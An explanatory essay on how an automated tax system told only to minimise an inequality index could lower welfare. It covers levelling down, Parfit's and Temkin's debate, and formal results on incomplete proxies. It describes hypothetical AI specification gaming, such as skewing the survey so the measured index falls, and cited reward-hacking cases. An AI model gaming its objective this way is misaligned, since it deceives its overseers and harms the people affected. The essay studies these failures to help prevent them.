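# Side effects of optimising a single social metric: how a policy told to reduce inequality can lower welfare

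## The instruction to reduce inequality, and the terms for what can go wrong

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is harm that a system does to something its objective leaves out, while it actually meets the target that the objective names. The usual examples involve robots and breakable household objects, but the target can also be a social statistic, such as an unemployment rate or an index of income inequality. Such a statistic tracks only one of the many features of a society that people care about, and a system that is good at moving it may also change the others, in whatever direction helps meet the target.

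Suppose a government gives a computer system control of taxes and public spending, with a single instruction to make measured income inequality as low as possible. The country has five people, with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100.

The system could tax the person on 100 and pay the money to the people on 10 and 20, which is presumably what the government had in mind. It could also tax the person on 100 and burn the money, or set the top tax rate so high that this person stops earning that income. Both would narrow the gap between top and bottom by making the better-off person worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Or the system could leave every income alone and change who is counted. The statistical office depends on public spending, so the system can influence its survey. If the survey skips the richest or the poorest person, the remaining incomes are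 closer together and measured inequality falls.

Each of these satisfies the instruction to "make measured inequality as low as possible". The government may hate burning the money, but the instruction gives no reason to prefer the transfer. If burning the money lowers the index further, it is the better option under the instruction.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagined a similar case in which a state uses reinforcement learning to find the tax rules that minimise economic inequality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. This one tries different taxes on the population, records what people do, and keeps revising the rules. Mökander and Schroeder assumed a broad political consensus behind the goal, which they admitted is very unlikely,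 because they wanted to see what would trouble people about such a system even when it worked.

In Mökander and Schroeder's set-up, policymakers must settle three things before switching the system on: its goal, the data it can use, and the levers it can control (what to tax, at what rates, with which exemptions and credits). They saw good reason to give it few levers, because such a system gives no weight to anything outside its goal or explicit constraints. They also noted, in a footnote, that the goal would need some yardstick or constraint to stop the system from aiming at complete levelling. One candidate was the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. By that principle, the system would fail if it burned money that could have gone to the person on 10.

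They expected a real goal to combine several measures, such as the Gini index (0 when all incomes are equal, close to 1 when one person has everything) and the Palma ratio, which compares the income share of the top tenth with that of the bottom four tenths. Combining measures is sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't protect against lower welfare here, because five people with incomes of 10 each get the best possible score on both.

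### Objective, policy, optimiser, proxy

The objective is the quantity that a system has to raise or lower. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, describe it as a mathematical expression whose value shows how well a model is doing at the task its designers set. Training lowers the expression when it measures error, as it sometimes does, and raises it when it measures reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning. The two cases differ only in sign, so the negative of an inequality index can serve as a reward.

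"Policy" has two meanings in this subject. In government, a policy is a measure such as a tax schedule. In machine learning, it is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, or, as Roff put it in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), a map from states to actions. An automated tax planner can involve both, since its machine-learning policy might be a rule that takes in this year's economic data and outputs next year's tax schedule, which is a government policy.

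The optimiser is whatever searches possible policies for one that scores well. It could be a learning algorithm running millions of trials or a civil servant with a spreadsheet. The main difference is how many unusual policies each one tries.

A proxy is a simpler, measurable stand-in for what the designer actually wants. According to Rudner and Toner, the usual way of building machine learning systems forces designers to specify a proxy instead of the real goal, and good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks. They distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, the design specification is what goes into the code, and the revealed specification is what the system does. One of their real-world cases is a tool Amazon developed to give strong job applicants high ratings. Its engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people the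 company had already hired, so it learned to reward resemblance to past hires. It marked down résumés containing words like "women's", which the engineers took several months to notice.

In the tax case, the ideal specification might be to reduce inequality, mostly by helping people at the bottom, without damaging anything else. The design specification is one index computed from one survey, and there are two gaps between it and the ideal. The first is between the index and actual inequality, because a survey can miss people and income is only part of how people live. (Mökander and Schroeder point out that it is easier to keep good records of how much money people have than of what they do with it.) The second is between actual inequality and everything else the government wants for the country. Closing one gap does nothing to close the other, and much of the confusion in this area comes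 from treating them as the same problem.

Anything in that second gap is an omitted variable, meaning something people care about that the objective does not mention. (Statisticians use the same phrase for an unrelated kind of bias.) Total income and the quality of the hospitals are both omitted variables here. Omitted variables can also be non-economic. Mökander and Schroeder were most concerned about personal freedom and citizens' sense of what they owe each other, neither of which appears in tax records.

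### Why omitted variables are at risk

Leaving something out of an objective might seem harmless. If the instruction does not mention hospitals, why would the system touch them?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them and *k* is smaller than *n*, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which people get exactly what they ask for and regret it.

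In the tax case, *n* covers everything that taxes and spending can affect, perhaps thousands of quantities, and *k* covers the few that enter the index. Suppose that cutting the hospital budget frees money for transfers, and that each further cut lowers the index slightly. The hospital budget has no weight in the objective, so the harm from a cut never counts against the gain. The budget can therefore reach an extreme value, because the optimiser keeps cutting until nothing is left or further cuts stop lowering the index. Russell's claim needs the word "often" because the optimiser would have no reason to change hospital spending if it had no effect on the index. Russell made the remark in an online discussion, and it was left to later work to build formal models and find the conditions under which it holds.

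Russell was one of several people responding to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), who argued in *The Myth Of AI* that the fear of intelligent machines was a distraction. Lanier thought the danger lay in the actuator, meaning whatever lets a program act on the physical world, and that the kind of program behind it made little difference. The two positions are closer than they look. Somebody who reads a program's recommended tax schedule before it becomes law can catch its errors, but a program with direct control of the treasury could act on them without review. This is the reasoning behind the advice to limit the levers.

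Two years later, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned the worry into a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since going round takes longer and an intact vase earns nothing. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The robot's reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so even a tiny advantage on the task can justify major disruption elsewhere.

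A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase, and nobody can list everything else that could be damaged, such as electrical sockets and the walls of the room. They thought the designer meant something closer to "perform the task subject to common-sense constraints", but nobody knows how to write down common sense. They classed this as a wrong objective, one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

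Amodei and colleagues also suggested that side effects will be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer. A vase, for example, is usually on the table because somebody put it there. The argument is weaker for an economy, because anyone who asks for less inequality already thinks the status quo is wrong in at least one respect, and may think so in others. It still has some force for hospitals, courts and schools, which exist because people worked to build them.

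### Three failures that look alike

When the tax system destroys the rich person's money, inequality falls, and a perfect survey would confirm it. The harm is to total income, which the objective left out, so it is a side effect in the strict sense.

Leaving the richest person out of the survey is a different kind of failure, because it lowers measured inequality while all five people have exactly the incomes they had before. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. Rudner and Toner collect several examples. In one, a boat in a racing game learned to earn points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. In another, a captive dolphin in Mississippi was given fish by its handler for bringing in litter, so it hid the litter in a corner of its habitat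 and tore off small pieces, exchanging each one for a fish.

Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, applies most naturally to gaming. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses may ordinarily be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Side effects can occur even when the measure still tracks the result, so better measurement does not prevent them. An accurate survey would stop anyone from lowering measured inequality by skipping the richest person, but it would still record a fall in inequality after the bonfire.

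The designer may also have intended the destruction of wealth. A government might believe that great fortunes corrupt politics, and might think it worth making the country poorer to be rid of them. If it knows the cost and accepts it, the system has done its job. Other people may be horrified, but their disagreement is with the government. Rudner and Toner similarly note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance because its designer is malicious or indifferent. Roff goes further and argues that choosing a reward is always a normative act. On her view, even a reward "hack" is negative only in relation to some outside value judgements, since a system built to maximise a score is doing what its builders told it to do.

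Ordinary redistribution raises the same difficulty in a milder form. The transfer to the people on 10 and 20 leaves the person on 100 worse off. Amodei and colleagues wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *Be Considerate* (2021), a paper on how artificial agents should take others into account, adds that an effect that is positive for one agent may be negative for another. Whether the loss at the top is a regrettable side effect of the transfer or part of its purpose depends on who is judging, not on any feature of the tax system.

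To tell whether a given case is a side effect or gaming, it helps to measure inequality by some means other than the official index, then show the designer the whole outcome and see whether they would have asked for it. The answer is not always clear. Suppose the system makes life so unpleasant for the richest person that they emigrate. Inequality among the remaining residents has truly fallen, so if "the country" means whoever lives there, the lost income and the exile are side effects. If the government meant those five people in particular, the system has gamed the figure by removing one of them. The instruction did not define the population, and quite possibly the government had never thought about it.

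The literature also uses these terms inconsistently. Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from "reward hacking", their term for gaming. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use "reward hacking" for undesirable outcomes of misspecified objectives in general, which covers both the bonfire and the doctored survey. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" is about as broad. In the summary given by the reading guide *Superintelligence 12*, the machine does what you ask, but the easiest way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive.

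Marklund and colleagues also observe that most published examples have been benign, and that designers can typically fix the problem by changing the objective. That should temper the more dramatic readings of Russell's remark, but designers can only fix a problem that someone has noticed. A government would presumably notice a burning treasury and rewrite the instruction quickly. Rudner and Toner worry more about slow misspecifications that become apparent only over long periods or at large scale, and these could easily arise in a tax system. If the easiest way to narrow the gap were a tax rule that made it slightly less worthwhile to train as a surgeon, the index would improve every year, and it might take a decade for anyone to connect the rule with the waiting lists.

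## How an inequality index can fall while people become worse off

The Gini index is one of the standard measures of income inequality, and an obvious candidate for the figure that the tax system has to minimise. To compute it, line up the incomes from lowest to highest and call them x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The formula is

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

where n is the number of people and i is a person's place in the line. The expression in brackets is the number of people below that person minus the number above, so in the country of five the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Multiplying each income by its weight and adding up the results gives the sum of the gaps between every possible pair of people. With incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 there are ten pairs, and their gaps come to 400. The bottom of the fraction is five times the total income of 200, which is 1,000. The index is therefore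 0.40. (In such a small country it can't get very close to 1. If one of the five had everything it would be 0.8, and this ceiling rises towards 1 as the population grows.)

Because the index divides by total income, it doesn't depend on how high incomes are. If a depression halves every income, the gaps and the total both halve, so G is still 0.40, as it would be if every income doubled. The index doesn't depend on the number of people either. A country of five million, with a million people on each of the five incomes, has the same G as the country of five.

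Much of this is deliberate, because comparing inequality in a rich country with inequality in a poor one requires a measure that separates the spread of incomes from their size. But even people who care a lot about equality may not accept that separation. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin compares a society where some people are at level 20 and others at level 10 with one where the levels are 2,000 and 1,000. He finds it hard to deny that inequality is worse in the richer society, where the gap is 1,000 rather than 10, though the Gini index is 0.17 in both if the two groups are the same size.

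The index also leaves out everything that isn't income. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), income and wealth are "inadequate proxies" for a range of important inequalities, because people want money mostly for other things, such as respect, opportunities and well-being, and because they need different amounts of it. Two people with incomes of 40 count as equal in the index, even if one spends half of that on medicine.

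### Five incomes and four measures

Economists expect an inequality index to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. For incomes, it requires the index to fall whenever a richer person gives money to a poorer one, provided the gap between them shrinks and nobody else's income changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a version for well-being, in which such a transfer makes the outcome morally better. In its example, four people start at 10, 2, 25 and 5, and three units pass from the first person to the second, leaving them at 7, 5, 25 and 5. If those numbers were incomes, the Gini index would fall from 0.44 to 0.37.

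The transfer principle only covers cases where the total stays the same. It doesn't restrict the other ways an index can fall, and the government can bring about at least three of them through its tax system.

| Measure | Incomes afterwards | Total | Gini index | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 200 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Transfer | 25, 35, 30, 40, 70 | 200 | 0.20 | The two poorest | The richest |
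| Destruction | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 | 140 | 0.23 | Nobody | The richest |
| Flattening | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 0 | Nobody | Everyone |
| Exclusion | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 (the survey skips the 10) | 200, of which the survey finds 190 | 0.33 | Nobody | Nobody |

In the transfer, the richest person pays 30 and each of the two poorest receives 15. The incomes in order are now 25, 30, 35, 40 and 70. The weighted sum is −100 − 60 + 0 + 80 + 280 = 200, and dividing it by 1,000 gives 0.20.

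In the destruction case, the top income falls by 60 and the person on 10 still has 10. The weighted sum is −40 − 40 + 0 + 80 + 160 = 160. Total income falls to 140, so the denominator is 700 and the index is 160/700, or about 0.23.

Flattening puts everyone on 8, so the index is 0. The richest person has lost 92 and the poorest has lost 2.

Excluding the poorest person from the survey changes no one's income. The four remaining incomes have weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the weighted sum is −60 − 30 + 40 + 300 = 250. The denominator is 4 × 190 = 760, and the index is 0.33. Leaving out the richest person instead would lower it further, to 0.25. The formula doesn't show that anyone is missing, because it works for four people as well as for five.

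Flattening therefore scores better than the transfer. A system choosing among these four measures solely to lower the index would pick flattening, the only one that makes everyone poorer.

Transferring income from the richest to the poorest lowers the index more than destroying the same amount. Burning 30 of the top income brings the index down to 0.33, while giving that 30 to the two poorest brings it down to 0.20. Even burning 60 lowers it less than the transfer does. If the system could move money without restriction or cost, it could keep transferring until everybody had 40, and the index would be 0.

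But the index is also 0 when everybody has 8, so the system's choice between the two outcomes depends on which is easier to bring about. Redistribution requires accurate records of who is poor, a way to pay them, and people who keep earning when the tax rate is high. Destroying income requires much less. It can also lower the index more than the transfer does without making all incomes equal. If the system capped every income at 30 and destroyed the excess, the five people would have 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30, and the index would be 0.17. Total income would be 120, and again nobody would have gained.

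The index can also rise when people gain. If the richest person finds another 20 and nobody loses anything, the index rises to 0.44, which counts as a failure under the instruction. Welfare economists usually accept a condition called Strong Pareto, under which an outcome is better if it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who cares only about reducing inequality will violate this condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on prioritarianism.

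### Parfit's objection

Philosophers were discussing cases like these long before anyone proposed automating a tax system. The best-known treatment is Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the published version of a lecture he gave in 1991. His numbers stand for how well off people are, not how much money they have, so each extra unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it. An extra 15 of income, by contrast, probably does more for someone on 10 than for someone on 100. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of benefits, therefore has a reason to prefer the transfer to doing nothing, even though total income is 200 in both cases.

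Parfit's Principle of Equality holds that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. He called someone who cares about nothing else a Pure Egalitarian, and compared three possible states with different levels of well-being. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. A Pure Egalitarian ranks the first state best, and so would give up about 50 units per person to close the one-unit gap in the second. A utilitarian ranks the first state worst. Most people who value both equality and well-being would rank it below the second but above the third.

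A Pure Egalitarian also has no reason to think it worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off. This is the same tie as the one between 8 and 40. Parfit thought that no one could plausibly value only equality. A tax system whose only objective is to lower the Gini index comes close to Pure Egalitarianism, although the index measures income rather than well-being, and relative gaps rather than absolute ones.

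Parfit's main target was the more sensible egalitarians, who value equality alongside other things. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must in one way be an improvement, however it comes about. Suppose a natural disaster reduces the better-off to the level of everyone else and helps no one. On the egalitarian view, this must be in one way welcome, which many people find absurd. Parfit called this argument the Levelling Down Objection.

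Parfit also gave an example about eyesight. After some genetic change, everyone is born as a twin, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons can transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its sibling. Parfit was inclined to think that doing this to every pair, as a policy, would be justified. If the surgeons instead removed the sighted twins' eyes and threw them away, leaving everyone blind, an index of inequality in eyesight would give that policy the same perfect score. Anyone who thinks natural inequality is bad in itself must accept that even the second policy achieves something, which Parfit expected most people to find impossible to believe.

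According to Hausman (2014), the principle of equality implies that levelling down is always good in one respect, but never implies that it is good all things considered. The objection to this implication is easily misread as accusing egalitarians of wanting to blind people. Some egalitarians reply that only the overall judgement matters. Parfit (2012) rejected this reply because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

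An egalitarian can accept that burning the money is good in one respect and still refuse to do it because the objections outweigh that benefit. A tax system that has only the index cannot make this distinction, because any change that improves the index counts as good overall. The objective can therefore be a bad one even if Parfit's critics are right about equality.

### Equality as one value among several

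Temkin, the most prominent of those critics, accepts the conclusion that is meant to count against his view. He believes that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some people are, because it is unfair for some to be blind through no fault of their own while others can see. He does not think anybody should be blinded, because he holds that equality "matters some" but "is not all that matters."

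He thinks the objection gets most of its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation cannot be worse or better than another unless it is worse or better for someone. He thinks the Slogan is false. One of his counterexamples is a world in which the wickedest people fare better than saints, which might seem bad although it isn't bad for anyone in it. Another comes from Parfit's earlier work. A woman can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait a couple of months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. Having the first child seems worse, but it isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise not exist, or for the happy child, who never exists.

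Parfit agreed that this kind of assumption could not carry the argument. He thought that it had less force than the Levelling Down Objection itself, which he described as having great force without being decisive. The crux is whether a person can give up the Slogan and still find it incredible that mass blindness is in any way an improvement. Temkin says he doesn't understand people who do. The philosopher Nils Holtug, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is one of them. He asks whether a world with people at 1, 1, 5 and 5 is really better in any respect than a world with people at 3, 7, 10 and 15, given how much worse off the worst-off are. (The Gini index is no help to either side here. It is higher in the first world, at 0.33 against 0.28, because the gaps are smaller there but the total is smaller still.)

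Temkin argues that equality is not the only ideal that would have terrible implications "if exclusively pursued". Pursuing only justice could mean refusing to imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives, and pursuing only utility could mean torturing an innocent person if enough other people each gained a tiny amount. So the government would not solve its problem by replacing the index with total income. If the poorest person lost all 10 of their income and the richest gained 20, total income would rise and the change would be counted as progress.

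Pluralist egalitarianism is the view that equality counts alongside other values. *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable*, a recent statement of this view, says that policies should properly balance raising each person's well-being with distributing it equally and fairly. The difficulty is deciding which balance is proper. Parfit pointed out that people who give weight to both values have no principled way to decide how much each matters, and can only claim that a particular decision seems right.

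A designer would have to decide how much weight to give inequality relative to total income. Suppose the new objective is total income minus 100 times the Gini index. The transfer then scores 180, doing nothing scores 160, destruction scores 117 and flattening scores 40, which is the order most people would want. If the designer cares more about equality and raises the weight to 1,000, flattening still scores 40, but the transfer scores 0 and doing nothing scores −200. The system would then choose flattening, which ruins everyone, even though the objective includes total income.

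Parfit's Strong Egalitarians hold that a loss of equality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody. His Moderates deny this, and hold that when inequality grows and nobody loses, the benefits to those who gain always outweigh the inequality. Parfit thought equality could still matter a good deal to a Moderate. If everyone starts at 100 and half the people rise to 101, inequality and benefit both increase a little. If half rise to 200, both increase much more. Because the two grow roughly in step, a Moderate can accept all such changes and still object when half rise to 200 while the other half fall to 70. A Moderate would always reject destruction and flattening, but might accept the transfer. A formula's weights determine whether it ranks outcomes as a Moderate would.

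### Reasons that depend on how inequality falls

Parfit saw a way for egalitarians to avoid the objection. The views described so far, which he called Telic, are about which outcomes are better. On a Deontic view, people should aim for equality for reasons such as fairness, but inequality isn't bad in itself. Someone with this view can hold that there is a reason to remove inequality only when removing it benefits the people who are worse off, which means there is no reason to burn the money.

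This is probably closer to what most governments mean. But an index computed from the final distribution cannot capture it, because the same final incomes can result from different changes. An objective based on this view would have to include a comparison of incomes before and after each policy, to show whether the people at the bottom had gained.

Deontic Egalitarianism also has drawbacks. Parfit imagined a world divided between two populations unaware of each other, one at 100 and the other at 200. Many people would think it better if everyone were at 140. A Deontic Egalitarian can't say so, because nobody has done anything wrong and the view doesn't compare states of affairs. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism do not fit neatly on either side of Parfit's distinction.

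### Priority to the worse off

Parfit's other alternative, which he called the Priority View and which is now usually known as prioritarianism, drops equality as an aim. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how they compare with anyone else. His analogy was that people high up a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would do so even if nobody were lower down.

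Standard prioritarianism adds up everyone's well-being after applying a function that always rises, but more and more slowly, so that a unit counts for more at the bottom than at the top. If the five incomes stand in for well-being, the transfer ranks first, because the 30 units count for more with the two poorest than with the richest. Doing nothing ranks second, destruction ranks below that, and flattening ranks last, because every loss lowers the total and is not offset by a gain in fairness. Exclusion achieves nothing as long as the sum covers all five people. Welfare functions, the formulas economists use to score a whole distribution, can also be designed so that every loss lowers the score.

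Parfit suspected that many people who talk about equality really hold this view. One of his examples is the philosopher Richard Norman, who wrote that the aim of giving extra resources to the ill and disabled is for everybody to have, as far as possible, "an equally worthwhile life". Levelling down could achieve that. Parfit suggested deleting the word "equally", which leaves the aim Norman presumably had. The government's instruction may contain the same mistake. One way to find out would be to ask the ministers whether they would see anything good in the richest person's money burning in an accident. If not, they want poor people to be better off and were using low inequality only as a proxy.

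Rawls's maximin principle gives the worst-off absolute priority, and Parfit read Rawls as an extreme prioritarian. The principle rules out flattening, which takes the poorest person from 10 to 8, and favours the transfer, which takes them to 25. It is less clear about destruction, because the poorest person has 10 whether or not the 60 is burned. If the money could not have reached them, an objective that contained only the lowest income would score both outcomes the same. Parfit found three different answers in Rawls's text on whether a gain for the better-off that leaves the worst-off unchanged makes things worse, better or neither. He thought Rawls's real view was that it makes things better. That view requires a tie-breaking rule under which, once the worst-off can gain no more, the next group's gains take priority, and so on up to the richest.

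Prioritarianism is disputed. Temkin objects that it allows vast increases in inequality if they make the worse-off even slightly better off, and that it fails to capture what egalitarians care about, which is how people fare relative to each other. The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that it doesn't fully escape levelling down either. As *Prioritarianism* (2014) reports, he reasons that when the better-off lose something and no one gains, the lost benefits are the ones with the least moral value, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. A prioritarian can answer that the sum matters, not the average, and the sum has fallen. But a designer who wrote an objective using the average over units of benefit instead of the sum would again reward levelling down. Buchak takes an intermediate position in *Relative Priority*, holding that the good of the relatively worse-off weighs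 more because they are relatively worse off, although inequality is not itself bad.

Some governments may want less inequality because of its effects. Parfit mentions envy, conflict, and the power it gives some people over others. These effects harm people, so a prioritarian or a utilitarian can count them without treating equality as good in itself. Burning the richest person's money might do some good if it ended that person's power over everyone else. But the index is calculated only from incomes, so it would fall by the same amount whether or not the person had ever had such power.

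## Why optimising part of what matters can lower the whole

Russell gave no proof of his remark about the variables an objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves something close to it in a mathematical model. In the model, a person wants to improve the world but has to act through a powerful machine, and cannot give the machine a complete list of what matters.

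The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about, such as health or freedom. The value of a state to the person, U, goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so a constraint function, C, measures how much a state demands, and only states where C is at most zero are feasible. C also goes up with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses resources and reducing it frees them. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

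The machine's proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and increases with each of those J. The machine moves through feasible states until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The model does not specify which states it passes through on the way.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. To prove this, suppose health is missing from the proxy and is still above its lower bound in the final state. The machine could lower health a little, which frees resources without changing the proxy, and spend those resources on a small increase in an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the machine would have kept going and the supposed final state was not final.

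The argument holds whatever the size of the two changes. The machine would choose an action that raised its target slightly even if this caused a large loss of health, just as further cuts to the hospital budget would still have improved the tax system's target.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anybody ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the lowest possible level of health is tolerable, a large gain elsewhere might make up for the loss of health.

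### Four attributes and one target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the example represents by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. The same arithmetic applies to a country whose four attributes are equality, output, health and freedom, none of which can go below 0.

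Suppose the country starts with equality at 2 and the other three at 5, for a total value of 17. The tax system's only objective is to raise equality. For the table, we assume it cuts the other three equally and only as much as necessary.

| Equality | Output, health and freedom (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 19.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
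| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At the start the squares add up to 79, so the country has resources to spare, and the system can raise equality to 5 without reducing output, health or freedom. Value rises by the same amount as equality. When equality reaches 5, the squares add up to 100 and value is 20, the highest the constraint allows.

Any further increase in equality has to reduce something else. The first unit past 5 lowers the total value by only about 0.1. Later increases have a larger effect, because an attribute takes more resources to increase the higher it already is. When equality is at 8, a small increase lowers the other three attributes by a combined amount about 2.3 times as large, and at 9 by about 3.6 times as large. The total value is back at 17 when equality reaches about 8.8, and it falls to 10 when output, health and freedom reach zero.

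*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. In this country it begins at 5. A government that reviewed the programme at 5 would find that value had risen with equality at every step, and might reasonably take this as evidence that equality was a good guide to value. If it reviewed the programme again at 8 and compared the country only with its starting point, it would still find an improvement, from 17 to 18.4, although value had been falling since 5.

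The decline could also be much faster. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case, the machine reduces an attribute missing from its objective by an arbitrarily large amount and gains almost nothing in return. The tax system could raise equality from 2 to 2.1 while wiping out health, and value would immediately drop from 17 to 12.1. An objective that counts only equality does not penalise this loss.

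Adding attributes to the objective only partly solves the problem. If the system maximises the sum of equality and output, both end at about 7.1 and health and freedom end at 0, for a total of 14.1. If it maximises the sum of equality, output and health, each ends at about 5.8 and freedom ends at 0. The total is then 17.3, slightly better than at the start. In the website example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every possible pair of target attributes and found that each pair eventually lowered total value.

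### When the loss has no limit

The tax system's damage stops at 10 because output, health and freedom cannot go below 0. Theorem 2 covers worlds in which missing attributes can fall much further. It requires that for any level of value, say 17, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least that much form a compact set when the lower bounds are ignored. A compact set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the world far enough in any one direction either violates the resource constraint or brings the value below the chosen level.

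When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers value to any given level or below, however low that level is, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The proof extends the one for Theorem 1. If the level is 17, for example, compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least 17 has the highest proxy score in that group. If a missing attribute has room to fall from there, the machine can lower it to raise the target slightly, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the group. The states with the highest proxy scores are therefore all worth less than 17.

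Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse. If compactness fails, some incomplete proxy can be maximised in a way that repeatedly brings value back up to a fixed level.

Compactness tends to hold when trades that are worth making at first become bad ones. This can happen because each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before, or because it uses more resources. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example in which neither happens. Two features, x and y, satisfy x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x for one more unit of y always raises value by 1, so maximising y alone also maximises value, whatever the lower bounds on x and y.

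In reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) disagreed about how much its theorems add to the intuition behind them. One welcomed a formal version of Russell's remark with general conditions attached. Another complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think the theorems were deeper than they are. A third doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences at all.

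The assumption that giving up anything always frees resources seems to me the most doubtful one for an economy.

In a real country, sick people earn less and pay less tax, so a system that needs revenue for transfers has some reason to keep people healthy. Theorem 1 no longer applies once cutting an attribute further stops helping the target.

### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation of why proxies fail. His main example has two features, happiness and beauty, neither of which can be negative. Value is their sum, x + y, and the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Value is highest when both features are at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If a system maximises happiness alone, it ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0.

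Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. If it is (3, 3), value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it is (2, 2), even this crude optimiser raises value from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one is harmful and the other is not.

The lower bound on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −1, happiness would reach about 4.29 and the total would be 3.29, which is worse than either starting point. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.32 however far beauty falls, so the total keeps falling as the bound is lowered. A designer can therefore use Theorem 2 to predict what would happen if the bounds were very low, but not to find out whether they are.

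Neth also objects that compactness rules out any value function with a floor. If value can't fall below some level, then every state that satisfies the constraint is at least that good, and the set of all such states is not compact, because attributes can decrease forever without using up resources. But proxies can still fail when value has a floor. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which never falls below 0 and ranks every pair of states in the same order as before. The system still ends with no beauty, and (3, 3) is still better than the result, but compactness no longer holds.

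Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible value, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy puts all the missing features at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it can never produce the best state. In the country with four attributes, the best state has all of them at 5, so the condition holds for every incomplete proxy. Neth defends the condition by imagining the features as parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good settlement would not leave every party outside the proxy with nothing.

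But an optimiser can fall short of the best state and still improve on the starting state, as it does from (2, 2). Actual Balance is a stronger condition that compares the result with the starting state. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that the optimiser leaves things worse than they were. The condition fails from (2, 2) but holds from (3, 3), where no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

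Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications as a proxy for good research. At first, more papers mean more research. Later, people save time by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Actual Balance holds for this department if papers with no significance would leave it worse off than it is now, however many it published.

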